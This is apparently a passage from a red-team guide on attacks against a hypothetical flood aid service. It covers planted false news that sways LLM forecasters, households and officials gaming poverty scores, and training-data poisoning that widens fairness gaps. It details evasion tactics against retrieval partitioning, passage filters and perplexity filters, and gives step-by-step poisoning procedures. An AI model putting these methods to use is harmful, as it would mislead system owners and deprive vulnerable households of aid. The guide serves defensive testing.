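Asking the model to identify false articles is an unreliable defence because it also flags many genuine ones. When Zhang and Stadie showed four of the models one passage at a time, the models labelled 98% of the false articles as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine passages. A model can't look up an event that happened after its training ended, so it has little basis for telling real news from invented news. In 29% of attacked runs, the AIA supervisor's explanation mentioned that only one report described the event or that other coverage omitted it. But the supervisor can replace the agents' average only when its confidence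 is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

An attacker might also try to make the forecast too vague to use by publishing two false articles that contradict each other. In this test, the contradictory articles made the system's forecasts more confident instead. The share of forecasts too small to act on fell from 68% without false articles to 31% with two contradictory ones, but the attacker could no longer control the direction of the forecasts.

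### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies found that one false article can mislead a forecaster, even if the attacker doesn't know which model will read it. Both also found weaker effects on forecasts of more distant events. In Zhang and Stadie's test, the false article reversed 72% of opposing seven-day stock forecasts and 54% of opposing 30-day ones. Flood forecasts are made only days ahead, so they may be among the more vulnerable to this attack.

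Extra articles seem to help the attacker more when they cover the invented event from different angles. Zhang and Stadie found that eight near-copies were little more likely to turn up in a search than one (28% versus 21%), but four articles that covered the same event from different angles raised the chance from 25% to 59%. Lu and Zhang found a steady gain up to ten articles. They wrote theirs from eight angles, such as a breaking report or an expert roundtable, which probably explains much of the difference from Zhang and Stadie's result with near-copies.

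The two studies also differ on accuracy. Lu and Zhang's attacks roughly doubled the error when they pushed towards "yes" or against the original forecast. In Zhang and Stadie's stock test, the share of forecasts that got the direction right barely changed, from 48% to 52%. The attacker had guessed each stock's direction in advance and was right about half the time. Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the guess was wrong and rose from 46% to 86% when it was right. An owner who looked only at average accuracy would miss an attack that controlled most forecasts.

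### Defences and what they do to honest news

Lu and Zhang accepted only articles from the 2,000 most frequent publishers in the archive. This blocked articles from unknown websites, but the attack regained its full effect when articles carried false publisher labels. A list of trusted publishers therefore needs to be combined with proof of each article's origin, such as a digital signature.

Lu and Zhang also tried filtering out text that is unusually predictable to a language model, which is typical of machine-written articles. With a threshold that rejected 5% of real news, the filter caught every planted article. They then raised the randomness setting of the model that wrote the articles, and the filter caught only 31% of them.

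Zhang and Stadie tested two stronger defences. In passage filtering, the model classifies each passage separately and discards those it labels as fabricated. In partitioned retrieval, the system splits the archive into eight parts, makes one forecast from each, and reports the median, so one false article can affect only one of the eight forecasts.

Both defences changed some decisions even without an attack. Rerunning an undefended system also changes some decisions, so the last column gives that rate for comparison.

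| Defence | Opposing forecasts switched, no defence | Opposing forecasts switched, with defence | Decisions changed when there is no attack | Decisions changed by a plain second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage filtering | 74% | 23% | 27% | 18% |
| Partitioned retrieval | 82% | 14% | 21% | 9% |

Passage filtering discarded 34% of genuine passages and 47% of genuine breaking news articles. This is a serious problem for a flood service, because the first true report of a failing dam would look just like an invented one.

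An attacker can get around either defence with little effort. Under partitioned retrieval, four articles written from different angles reached several parts of the archive and raised the switching rate from 15% to 38%. To get past the filter, Zhang and Stadie took real articles and changed one fact in each. The filter removed only 35% of these articles, and they reversed 32% of opposing forecasts whether or not the filter was on.

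With both defences in place, the switching rate was 11% against four invented articles and 7% against four altered real ones, close to the 9% from a plain second run. Sixteen altered copies raised it to 18%. This counted as a defeat for the defences under a rule Zhang and Stadie had set beforehand, but with only 42 questions, the difference from a plain second run could be chance. Together, the defences discarded 39% of genuine passages and needed 48 model calls per forecast. Using both also requires control of the archive, which a system that searches the open web doesn't have.

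### The fake polls of August 2026

In August 2026, an unknown firm called Median Strategies published invented polls for three US elections. Its Wisconsin poll showed Francesca Hong leading David Crowley by 23 points in the Democratic primary for governor, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026), but Crowley won. Another poll put Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, about 12 points ahead of her challenger. Bass shared it on social media, and news outlets reported it as real.

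*What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that prediction markets moved slightly. On Kalshi, the price of a bet on Bass rose from about 63 to 65 cents within fifteen minutes, a two-point rise in her implied chance of winning. On Polymarket, about twenty accounts traded thousands of contracts in her favour within minutes, though a typical trade that week had been under $10. The fake polls for Wisconsin and Nevada had no visible effect.

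The evidence that the fake polls were a scheme to profit from bets is weak, though many people suspected one. Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls* reports that their creator, a graduate named Rahil Prakash, said he had wanted to see how easily fake polls could spread. He denied placing any related bets. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that Kalshi found no such bets in his account, and that a Polymarket employee said he didn't appear to have an account there. Polymarket's overseas site allows anonymous trading, so its check can't rule out bets there. Kalshi argued that the small price change showed how well markets filter out misinformation, though it has a business interest in that conclusion.

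It isn't known whether any AI forecaster used the polls, but news coverage of a poll is the sort of evidence they search for. Editors at the New York Times and the poll tracker FiftyPlusOne, who kept the polls out of their databases, asked the firm for the missing details and got no reply. The forecasters in the two studies can't ask a polling firm for details. Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, told Peoples and colleagues that she might have accepted the polls if the firm had given plausible answers.

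A prediction market's page can also contain false evidence that no attacker planted. *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes an analysis that found that Polymarket's AI-written news timelines cited stories that didn't exist. A forecaster that reads such a page could be misled, so a team should include a few accidental errors of this kind in its tests.

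### Testing in a closed archive

A team can run the test without publishing anything, as both studies did. For the invented flood service, the team copies the local news archive to a computer without internet access and picks 200 past dates, including some just before real floods. For each date, the forecaster may search only articles the archive had collected by then. The dates must fall after the model's training ended, and the team should test the model on a few outcomes without giving it any news, to check whether its training data included them.

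A team member who can't see the search queries then writes one false article for each date, reporting, for instance, that the dam is about to open its gates. Another person checks that the reported event didn't happen, because an invented report that turns out to be true would spoil the result. Zhang and Stadie used a web search and a human reviewer for this check.

The team runs the forecaster four times for each date, changing only the added article. The results for dry days might look like this.

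| Added article | Average flood probability | Dry days at 60% or above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 4% |
| None, second run | 31% | 5% |
| Balanced article about the dam | 34% | 7% |
| False report of a release | 49% | 28% |

The false claim adds 15 points beyond the effect of a balanced article, and it would trigger payments on another 21% of dry days. The team should run the test once with the article placed directly in the model's input and once with the forecaster doing its own search. If the article has a large effect only when the team supplies it, the search is protecting the forecaster, and the team should try several articles written from different angles before relying on that protection.

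Testers need to score accuracy separately for dry days and flood days. Suppose the forecast is 45% on one dry day and one flood day, and a false article raises both to 65%. The Brier score worsens from 0.20 to 0.42 on the dry day and improves from 0.30 to 0.12 on the flood day. The average worsens only from 0.25 to 0.27, even though the article has caused the service to pay out on a dry day.

Zhang and Stadie paid about 26 cents in computing costs for each forecast from the AIA Forecaster and 0.3 cents for each one made from a single search. At those prices, four runs on 200 dates would cost only roughly $210 with the AIA Forecaster or $2.40 with a single search.

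Before the owner adopts a defence, the team should also test it on genuine early reports of past floods, to see how many true warnings it suppresses. A simpler precaution is to calculate the forecast with and without the news. If the forecast is 48% from the gauges alone and 64% with the news added, the duty officer calls the dam operator before any money goes out. The call takes a little time during a real emergency, and the precaution relies on an officer whom an attacker may also try to deceive.

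## Can a targeting algorithm be gamed so that vulnerable households lose out?

People can game a targeting algorithm, and if the budget is fixed, another household loses each payment they gain. In Colombia, local officials appear to have done this on a large scale after they learned how the government calculated its poverty score. The evidence on ordinary households is more mixed. Some hide their televisions from interviewers, but there is little sign that they stop buying them.

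### How a poverty score works

Where most people work without payslips or tax records, a government can't look up who is poor. Many governments instead use a proxy means test, which predicts a household's spending from things an interviewer can see or ask about. Statisticians fit a formula to a sample of households whose spending is known, linking spending to traits such as the type of roof, the number of children or whether there is a refrigerator. Interviewers then record the same traits for all other households.

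Suppose the invented flood service predicts monthly spending per person as $40, plus $12 for a metal roof and $15 for a television, minus $6 for each child. A family with a metal roof, a television and three children has a prediction of $49. If the service pays the 2,000 households with the lowest predictions, and the highest prediction among them is $36, this family gets nothing. If the family hides the television, its prediction falls to $34 and it receives the money.

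An aid programme could estimate poverty from phone records instead of an interview. Lending apps already score borrowers on their calls, texts and other phone use.

These predictions are imprecise even when everyone is honest. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (Yamin, 2026) cites an average exclusion error of about 72% for basic proxy means tests in nine African countries.

### What a false answer costs another household

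Suppose 1,600 of the 2,000 households that the flood service pays are poor. The other 900 of the valley's 2,500 poor households get nothing, an exclusion error of 36%. The limited budget accounts for 20 percentage points of this, and ranking mistakes account for the other 16.

If 200 better-off households game the ranking and displace 200 poor ones, 1,100 poor households get nothing and the exclusion error rises to 44%. This is the worst case for 200 gamers, because some of the households they push off the bottom of the paid list may also be better-off. If 60% of the displaced households are poor, the gamers displace 120 poor households and the exclusion error is about 41%.

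In a programme that pays everyone below a fixed score, gaming first increases spending, and poor households lose out later if the government cuts the programme to save money.

A household can game the score by misreporting its traits. An official can alter the records of many people he favours. The formula's designer can exclude a group without falsifying any record, through the choice of traits, weights or cut-off.

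### Households that hide a television

In 2015, Indonesia's government interviewed 25 million households to decide who should get benefits. For *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) worked with the government to randomise some of the questions across the country's 34 provinces. Interviewers asked about flat-screen televisions in some provinces and the number of rooms in the others. They also asked about either phone SIM cards or toilets. Village meetings had explained the purpose of the interviews, but the government kept the eligibility formula secret.

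About six months later, a separate national survey asked some 300,000 households about all of these things. Households in the provinces with the television question were 15% less likely to report owning a flat-screen television. The survey did not affect who got benefits, but people may have feared that it did.

Shops' sales of televisions did not fall, and Banerjee and colleagues estimate that at least 96% of the drop in reported ownership came from misreporting. This means that roughly one owner in seven did not report having one. Only about 11% of households reported owning such a television, so the drop was less than two percentage points of all households. It had disappeared a year later. The questions about rooms, toilets and SIM cards had no detectable effect on what people reported.

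Banerjee and colleagues found reassuring evidence that proxy means tests don't discourage people from buying useful things. The finding is less reassuring for a red team, because hiding a television distorts the ranking as much as selling one. The 15% figure also comes from a survey with no money at stake, and lying may be more common in an interview that determines benefits.

### Households that change how they use a phone

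In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested gaming directly with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, Kenya. They installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as the number of calls and the battery level. The app imitated a lending app, but financial regulations ruled out real loans, so it paid weekly rewards instead.

The researchers first measured how hard each behaviour was to change. In some weeks, participants got a flat reward, so the researchers could observe their normal phone use. In others, the app paid participants for one randomly chosen behaviour at a random rate, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers then compared the two kinds of week to see how strongly people responded to the payments.

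Björkegren and colleagues assumed that changing a behaviour by an amount d costs a person ½cd², where c is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. The first extra call is therefore easy, and each one after it is harder. If the app pays β for each call, a person gains most by making β/c extra calls. The table applies this formula to a reward of one cent per action.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions a week at one cent each |
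|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting a text from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The estimate for sending texts was imprecise, but the order makes sense because texts are cheaper than calls, and making a call is easier than getting someone else to make one.

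People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as those at the 10th. These differences cause most of the harm, because the ranking would stay the same if everybody sent 29 extra texts, but when only some people do, they overtake others in identical circumstances.

### A formula that allows for gaming

A standard formula uses the weights that best fit people's normal behaviour. It minimises the average of (y − α − β′x)², where y is the correct payment for a person, x is the list of their normal behaviours, β is the list of weights and α is a constant. Björkegren and colleagues' strategy-robust formula instead minimises the average of

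(y − α − β′(x + C⁻¹β))²

Here C holds the costs of changing each behaviour, and C⁻¹β is the change in behaviour that the weights will cause. A larger weight on texts uses more of the information in them, but it also gives people more reason to fake them. The formula therefore tends to put less weight on behaviours that are easy to fake. When the target was income, the standard formula deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and the strategy-robust one deducted 0.107 cents.

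In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed that they fit a target description, such as being a high earner. Some participants knew only the target. Others also saw the formula in plain words and a calculator that showed what they would earn. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* gives one such formula: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

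The table shows the typical gap between the payment a person received and the correct one (the root mean squared error), averaged over eight targets.

| Formula | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard formula's error by 23% and the strategy-robust formula's by 11%. When disclosed, the strategy-robust formula had an error 9.3% higher than the secret standard formula's. An earlier draft, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), put this figure at about 8%.

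An aid agency shouldn't expect the same percentages. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed formulas was small enough to be due to chance. Phone use explained only 2.6% of the variation in income, so neither formula identified high earners well. Participants also gained by looking rich, while someone who wants aid has to look poor, often by using the phone less. People seemed to respond less when the app deducted money for a behaviour than when it paid for one.

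### Officials who change the answers

Colombia's Census of the Poor gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on housing, utilities, education and family make-up. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and software, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) analysed the urban records of about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003.

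Local officials learned the formula sometime after July 1997. A sharp drop then appeared at a score of 47, with many families at or just below it and far fewer just above. Camacho and Conover found no such drop in three national household surveys in which a low score brought no benefit, so a change in the economy is an unlikely explanation.

Camacho and Conover also looked for municipalities where an unusually high share of families had given almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97% scored below 47, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the recorded scores. Whoever lowered the scores had therefore mostly falsified the answers, which the software then used to calculate the scores. A few municipalities had clusters of zero scores, which no set of answers could produce.

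The records don't show who made each change. Some families may have lied, and there were stories of people hiding belongings or borrowing children for the interview. But the cliff was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, and apparently smaller where there were more community organisations and newspaper readers. This suggests that local politicians were trading benefits for votes. According to Björkegren and colleagues' 2020 draft, a later version of the Colombian study estimated that the manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

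None of the three studies gives a rate of gaming that a red team could apply to another programme. In Kenya, researchers encouraged participants to game the formula, and in Indonesia, researchers measured lying in a survey that had no effect on benefits. Together, the results suggest that gaming is common when it is easy and people know what to change, and that officials may do more damage than households because one official can alter hundreds of files.

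### Designers who choose the weights

Real cases of a designer setting weights to exclude a group are hard to find, perhaps because a harmful weight looks like an ordinary technical choice. Suppose 400 of the valley's 2,500 poor households are herders. A designer who wants to exclude them could add a large amount to a household's predicted spending for each cow it owns. If anyone objects, the designer can truthfully answer that cattle are a form of wealth.

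| Poor households | Number | Excluded before | Excluded after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herders | 400 | 36% | 80% |
| Others | 2,100 | 36% | 30% |
| All | 2,500 | 36% | 38% |

The share of poor herders who are excluded more than doubles, but the overall exclusion error rises by only two points, which an owner could easily dismiss.

A designer can also change who benefits without changing any prediction. In simulations with survey data from nine African countries, Yamin compared two ways of dividing the same budget using the same predictions. The standard method treated each prediction as exact and gave the most money to those who looked poorest. Yamin's method allowed for errors in the predictions and reached about 1.8 times as many poor people. Yamin meant it as an improvement, but a dishonest designer could deliberately choose the method that reaches fewer poor people.

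A designer could also corrupt the survey data used to fit the formula, or deceive an auditor who checks it for fairness.

### Should the formula be secret?

Governments usually publish the questions in a proxy means test but keep the formula secret. In Kenya, secrecy worked well against ordinary participants. Among those who knew only the target, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the wrong direction, while 75% went in the right direction among those who saw the formula.

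A determined attacker can work out a secret formula. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in one day. The television owners in Indonesia didn't need to know the formula, because the question alone made some of them cautious.

Keeping the formula secret gives the least protection against the people who run the programme. The cliff in Colombia appeared after officials learned the formula, and they could change the records themselves. Secrecy also stops families from checking their own scores and makes it harder for outsiders to notice that most poor herders get nothing. European data protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions.

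Organisations often combine secrecy with regular retraining, but this can fail too. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a formula that was easy to game. Its squared error was 0.25 on the original data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining on the gamed data reduced the error to about 1,500, but it rose back to about 4,200 in the next round. The strategy-robust formula's error was about 7. The researchers chose settings that made gaming very harmful, so the example shows only that repeated retraining can fail to produce a lasting improvement.

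The flood service should assume that its formula will leak, and publish it if tests show that the resulting loss of accuracy is tolerable. If the loss is too large, the service could instead give the formula to independent reviewers. Even with a published formula, precise gaming is harder because the exact cut-off depends on everyone else's score, so nobody knows it until the ranking is complete. If the service publishes the formula, it should also let families see and correct their own records, and log every change an official makes.

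### Testing on a copy of the ranking

A team can run these tests on a copy of the household records without contacting or paying anyone. The team first lists how a household could fake each trait and how far that would raise it in the ranking. For the invented service, the list might look like this.

| Trait | How to fake it | Effort | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | Carry it to a neighbour's house | Ten minutes | 900 |
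| One more child | Borrow a cousin's child for the interview | An afternoon | 350 |
| No metal roof | Replace the roof with thatch | Weeks of work | 700 |

Of the three traits, the television is clearly the easiest for households to falsify. An official with access to the database can falsify all three equally easily, so the team should rank the traits separately for officials.

A week is too short for an experiment like the one in Kenya, but the team can ask local people how hard each trait is to fake. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to predict how others would respond to rewards, and compared the predictions with the measured difficulty of faking each trait. The correlation was only 0.30, but a formula based on these guesses achieved about 80% of the predicted improvement for income, though none for intelligence. Guesses may be good enough to decide which traits to test first.

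#### False answers from households

Next, the team picks television owners at random, removes the television from their records and ranks everyone again. It repeats this a few hundred times at each rate, because the result depends on which households lie. The average exclusion error might look like this.

| Share of owners who hide a television | Only better-off owners hide it | Poor owners hide it at the same rate |
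|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 36% |
| 5% | 38% | 37% |
| 15% | 42% | 39% |
| 30% | 48% | 41% |

The damage is smaller when poor television owners lie too, because some of them regain their places. The team should also run the ranking without the television question. If the exclusion error is then 40%, dropping the question is better when the algorithm's owner expects 15% of better-off television owners, but few poor ones, to lie. If the algorithm's owner expects only 5% of the better-off group to lie, the question is still worth keeping.

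#### Records altered by officials

The checks from Colombia are easy to copy. The team recalculates every score from the recorded answers, searches for batches of nearly identical interviews and looks for a sharp drop in the number of families just above last year's cut-off. Suppose 180 families scored within one point below that cut-off and 95 within one point above it. If scores were spread evenly across those two points, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in a million. But a careful official would avoid creating such a drop by lowering scores well past the old cut-off.

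Repeat interviews can catch false records. Staff from another district revisit a random sample of paid households and compare what they see with the records. If 5% of the records are false in a way that a visitor would notice, 60 visits have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The team can also plant false records in the copy and count how many the owner's usual checks find.

#### Changed weights and missing people

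To imitate a dishonest designer, the team raises and lowers each weight by 10% and 25%, removes traits one at a time and tries other eligibility conditions, such as five years' residence in the valley. After each change, it calculates the exclusion error for every vulnerable group. If a change barely affects the overall error but doubles the error for herders, whoever proposed it should justify it in writing.

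In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) use a similar method for planning. Using data on cash transfers in Ethiopia, they recalculated a programme's benefits as they varied data coverage, the share of households eligible and the payment size. They released their software, which a red team could adapt to search for harmful settings.

These calculations need a measure of poverty that doesn't come from the score, such as a recent survey of household spending. Estimates for small groups are imprecise. If the survey includes only 50 poor herding households and 36% of them are excluded, the true exclusion rate for such households could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 49%.

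The team needs a separate count of people missing from the records. A score based on phone use can't rank a family without a phone, and a three-year-old household list leaves out anyone who has arrived since. Suppose 300 poor families moved into the valley after the flood service's survey. Because all of them are excluded, the true exclusion error is 1,200 out of 2,800, or 43%, while the error calculated from the service's records is still 36%. Changing the weights can't help these families, so the team has to look for them outside the database, for example by comparing the list with school registers or by walking through a settlement and checking whether its residents are on the list.

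## Can poisoned data make a model discriminate while its accuracy holds?

Poisoned data can make a model discriminate while its accuracy barely changes. In one test on US census records, false rows equal to 10% of the training data cut accuracy by 2 percentage points and widened the gap between men and women from 4 points to 20. Attacks that cause more extreme discrimination usually reduce accuracy much more.

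This attacker corrupts the survey used to fit the poverty formula, whereas a household that hides its television changes only its own record. The fault affects every ranking because, unlike a backdoor, it needs no trigger.

### How accuracy can hide a gap

The fairness gap is the difference between groups in the share of people selected. Suppose the invented valley has 8,000 majority and 2,000 minority households, and a quarter of each group is poor. An attack might change the payments like this.

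| | Majority households paid | Minority households paid | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,600 (20%) | 400 (20%) | 0 points |
| After | 1,760 (22%) | 240 (12%) | 10 points |

The attack takes money from 160 minority households and gives it to 160 majority households, so it changes 320 of 10,000 decisions. Even if all 320 new decisions are wrong, accuracy falls by at most 3.2 points.

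Accuracy may not fall at all. Suppose the service originally paid 64% of the poor households in each group, and every household that lost or gained a payment was poor. The number of mistakes and the overall exclusion error of 36% stay the same. But the service now pays 1,440 of the 2,000 poor majority households (72%) and only 160 of the 500 poor minority households (32%). This 40-point difference is the equal opportunity gap, the difference between groups in how often a model selects people who qualify. The equalised odds gap is the larger of this difference and the difference between groups in how often the model wrongly selects people who don't qualify.

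### The first attacks on fairness

*Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) proposed an attack that starts with a real record and flips its label. The attacker trains the model with this record included, then uses a gradient to find a small change to the record's features that would make the model more unfair. The attacker makes the change, retrains and repeats until further changes stop increasing the unfairness.

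The fairness gap is hard to optimise directly because it changes only when somebody's outcome flips, so Solans and colleagues used a smoother target. They took clean records and labelled everyone in the disadvantaged group as deserving the favourable outcome and everyone in the advantaged group as not deserving it. The attacker then looks for poisoned data that makes the model perform as badly as possible on those labels, which means rejecting the disadvantaged group and accepting the advantaged one.

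The researchers tested the attack on synthetic data and on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 people in Florida used to predict whether a person will be rearrested within two years. They also tested a black-box version, planned on a substitute model without querying the target. Both the white-box and black-box attacks widened the gap between groups and had a more modest effect on accuracy. On COMPAS, the black-box attack became erratic above about 20% poison and sometimes reduced accuracy enough for the model's owner to notice. Poison designed for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, had less effect on decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests.

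Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, added two methods. Their influence attack also uses gradients, so the attacker needs the model or a good substitute. It tries to increase the model's error plus λ times

(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ)

Here zᵢ is a number representing person i's group, z̄ is its average over all N people, and d(xᵢ) is person i's distance from the model's boundary between acceptance and rejection. The sum is large when the model places one group well on the favourable side of that boundary. A larger λ shifts the attack from accuracy towards fairness.

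The anchoring attack is simpler and needs the training data but not the model. In the flood service, the attacker would pick a majority household that the survey lists as not poor and add copies that list it as poor. The attacker would also pick a minority household listed as poor and add copies that list it as not poor. The copies pull the model's decisions about similar households toward these false labels.

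Mehrabi and colleagues tested both attacks on COMPAS, German credit records and a survey of drug use. They measured discrimination by gender and added up to one poisoned row for every clean row. The influence attack widened the gaps between genders most, while the anchoring attack tended to reduce accuracy less.

Two attempts to replicate these results, both titled *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, had mixed success. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022) could not reproduce the results from the original paper alone, but by using its code and making many assumptions they found support for three of its five main claims. Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues found that both attacks affect fairness. The effect therefore seems real, but its size is less certain.

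### The Adversarial Bias attack, step by step

In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) try to make a model decide by group alone, giving the favourable outcome to everyone in the advantaged group and nobody else. Suppose the flood service trains its model on a survey of 1,000 households, 800 majority and 200 minority, with 25% of each group poor. The attacker adds 100 majority rows labelled poor and 100 minority rows labelled not poor. The survey now lists 300 of 900 majority households (33%) and 50 of 300 minority households (17%) as poor. A model that uses group membership would learn that majority households are more likely to be poor, although the two groups in the valley have the same poverty rate.

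Chan and Tong prove that enough rows of this kind will make a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats each feature as separate evidence, decide by group alone. The proof allows unlimited poison. To do more damage with fewer rows, their attack chooses them as follows:

1. The attacker sets a total number of poisoned rows and divides it into batches.
2. The attacker trains a substitute model on the clean data and any poison added so far.
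3. A formula picks the group from which the next batch will come.
4. The attacker finds real records in that group that the substitute doesn't yet treat as intended, such as minority households it would pay. If there are none, the attacker makes up records with random features.
5. The attacker adds copies of these records with the desired label, and returns to step 2 until all the batches are in.
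6. The attacker builds 100 candidate datasets and keeps the one with the best combination of unfairness and accuracy.

The published formula for step 3 doesn't distinguish between the groups. It counts the rows that fit the attacker's pattern, subtracts those that don't, and divides by the total. Each poisoned row fits the pattern, so it changes the result by the same amount whichever group it comes from. A team that rebuilds the attack needs its own rule for choosing a group, such as trying both and keeping the one that widens the gap more.

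Chan and Tong compared their attack with anchoring, using four types of model and the three datasets that Mehrabi and colleagues had used. The table shows some of the COMPAS results as percentage-point changes from the clean model. Poisoned rows added by the attacker made up half of the training data. For anchoring, the table gives results for the candidate dataset with the best accuracy and the one with the widest gaps.

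| Attack | Model | Accuracy | Fairness gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random anchoring, best accuracy | Logistic regression | −0.3 | +15.5 | +33.6 |
| Random anchoring, best accuracy | Decision tree | −1.3 | −7.2 | −5.0 |
| Random anchoring, widest gaps | Logistic regression | −13.4 | +60.8 | +66.5 |
| Chan and Tong's attack | Logistic regression | −28.1 | +76.8 | +77.0 |
| Chan and Tong's attack | Decision tree | −30.6 | +77.5 | +77.5 |

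Chan and Tong's attack reduced accuracy by 4 to 42 points across all twelve combinations of dataset and model. An owner who checked only accuracy would probably notice most of these losses. The older anchoring attack was much harder to spot on logistic regression, but it made the decision tree fairer.

The attacker needs the training data, including each person's group, but not the model's parameters. Chan and Tong left to future work the case where the attacker's substitute model differs from the target model, so the attacker may need to know what type of model the owner uses.

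### Attacking a model trained to be fair

An owner who limits the gap during training may still end up with a discriminatory model, because the limit applies to the training data. False rows in that data can make the model look fair when it treats real people unfairly.

Xu, Liu and colleagues built F-Attack for this situation in *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022). The attacker needs the clean data and trains their own model, keeping it fair on that data. F-Attack repeatedly finds the possible record on which this model does worst, adds it to the poison, and updates the model. Each added record must be within a set distance of the average record with the same label, so that the poison looks ordinary.

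The census result at the start of this section comes from using this attack on a linear classifier trained on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict income. Poisoned rows labelled as men widened the equal opportunity gap from 3.7 to 19.6 points and reduced accuracy from 81.7% to 79.6%. When Xu and colleagues labelled the rows as women instead, accuracy fell to 76.9% but the gap stayed at about 3 points. On COMPAS, with race as the group, the same amount of poison raised their measure of unfairness by at most 4 points. An attacker who can't test the poison beforehand may therefore reduce the model's accuracy without making it much less fair.

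### Do these results carry over to poverty forecasts?

These experiments used yes-or-no labels, while a poverty formula usually learns from recorded spending. An interviewer could attack it by adding $30 to the recorded monthly spending of 20 of the 200 minority households in the survey, which would raise the group's average by $3. If the formula included a trait found only in that group, the trait's weight might rise by about $3. A family with that trait whose predicted spending was $34 would move to $37 and could lose its payment.

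A fixed budget also limits the fairness gap. If all 2,000 payments went to majority households, the service would pay 25% of the majority and none of the minority. The gap in the majority's favour could never exceed those 25 points, far below the 77 points in Chan and Tong's results. The equal opportunity gap has no such limit, because the service could in theory pay every poor majority household and no poor minority household.

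Chan and Tong's models also took each person's group as an input. A poverty formula may leave out ethnicity, but an attacker might use a substitute such as village or number of cattle. The attack would probably be weaker if the substitute predicted ethnicity poorly.

Poisoning as much data as Chan and Tong did is unrealistic for most surveys, because someone would notice 1,000 extra households. But an attacker can distort the data on a small group with fewer changes. Relabeling 20 of the survey's 50 poor minority households as not poor changes only 2% of all rows but cuts the minority's recorded poverty rate from 25% to 15%. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (2021) proves that fair learning from corrupted data is especially hard when one group is under-represented, whatever learning algorithm the owner uses.

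Added rows can make a model less fair even when they are true. In an experiment in *On the Cause of Unfairness* (2023), increasing the number of high-earning men's records in the Adult dataset by 200% made the model less fair. A survey contractor could have a similar effect by recording true answers from too many poor majority households.

For flood forecasts, the groups might be villages. An attacker could corrupt old flood records from one village so that the model misses more floods there, while accuracy across the valley stays high. None of these experiments tested such an attack.

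### Removing the poison without removing the minority

Xu and colleagues' defence, Robust Fair Classification (RFC), takes each combination of group and label, such as minority households labelled poor, and finds the direction in which its records vary most. It picks out the most extreme 10% of records at each end, then retrains the model leaving out one of these sets at a time. It discards the set whose removal most improves accuracy and fairness on clean validation data, and repeats the search.

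The table shows how RFC and two other defences did against F-Attack on Adult, with 10% poison labelled as men. SEVER removes records with an unusual influence on training. *FR-Train* (2020) describes training the model against a second model that tries to tell clean data from poisoned data.

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Equal opportunity gap, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Equal opportunity gap, attacked |
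|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 3.7 points | 79.6% | 19.6 points |
| SEVER | 81.2% | 4.0 points | 77.3% | 6.3 points |
| FR-Train | 80.5% | 5.2 points | 76.6% | 4.4 points |
| RFC | 81.1% | 4.1 points | 80.8% | 4.8 points |

All three closed most of the gap, but only RFC kept accuracy close to its original level. RFC needs a clean validation set, which the flood service could get by sending trusted staff to resurvey some households. Xu and colleagues tested RFC only on linear models.

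Other filters can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested EPIc, a filter that removes training examples that look like outliers. Real examples from rare groups often look like outliers too. In a test on photographs of faces, accuracy for the worst-served group was 40.5% when EPIc ran normally and 54.8% when the researchers prevented it from removing rare groups. Overall accuracy was about 94% both times.

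Giving rare examples extra weight can also backfire. In the same study, a method that did this raised the success rate of a backdoor attack from 0.3% to 97.7%, because it gave extra weight to the poisoned examples too.

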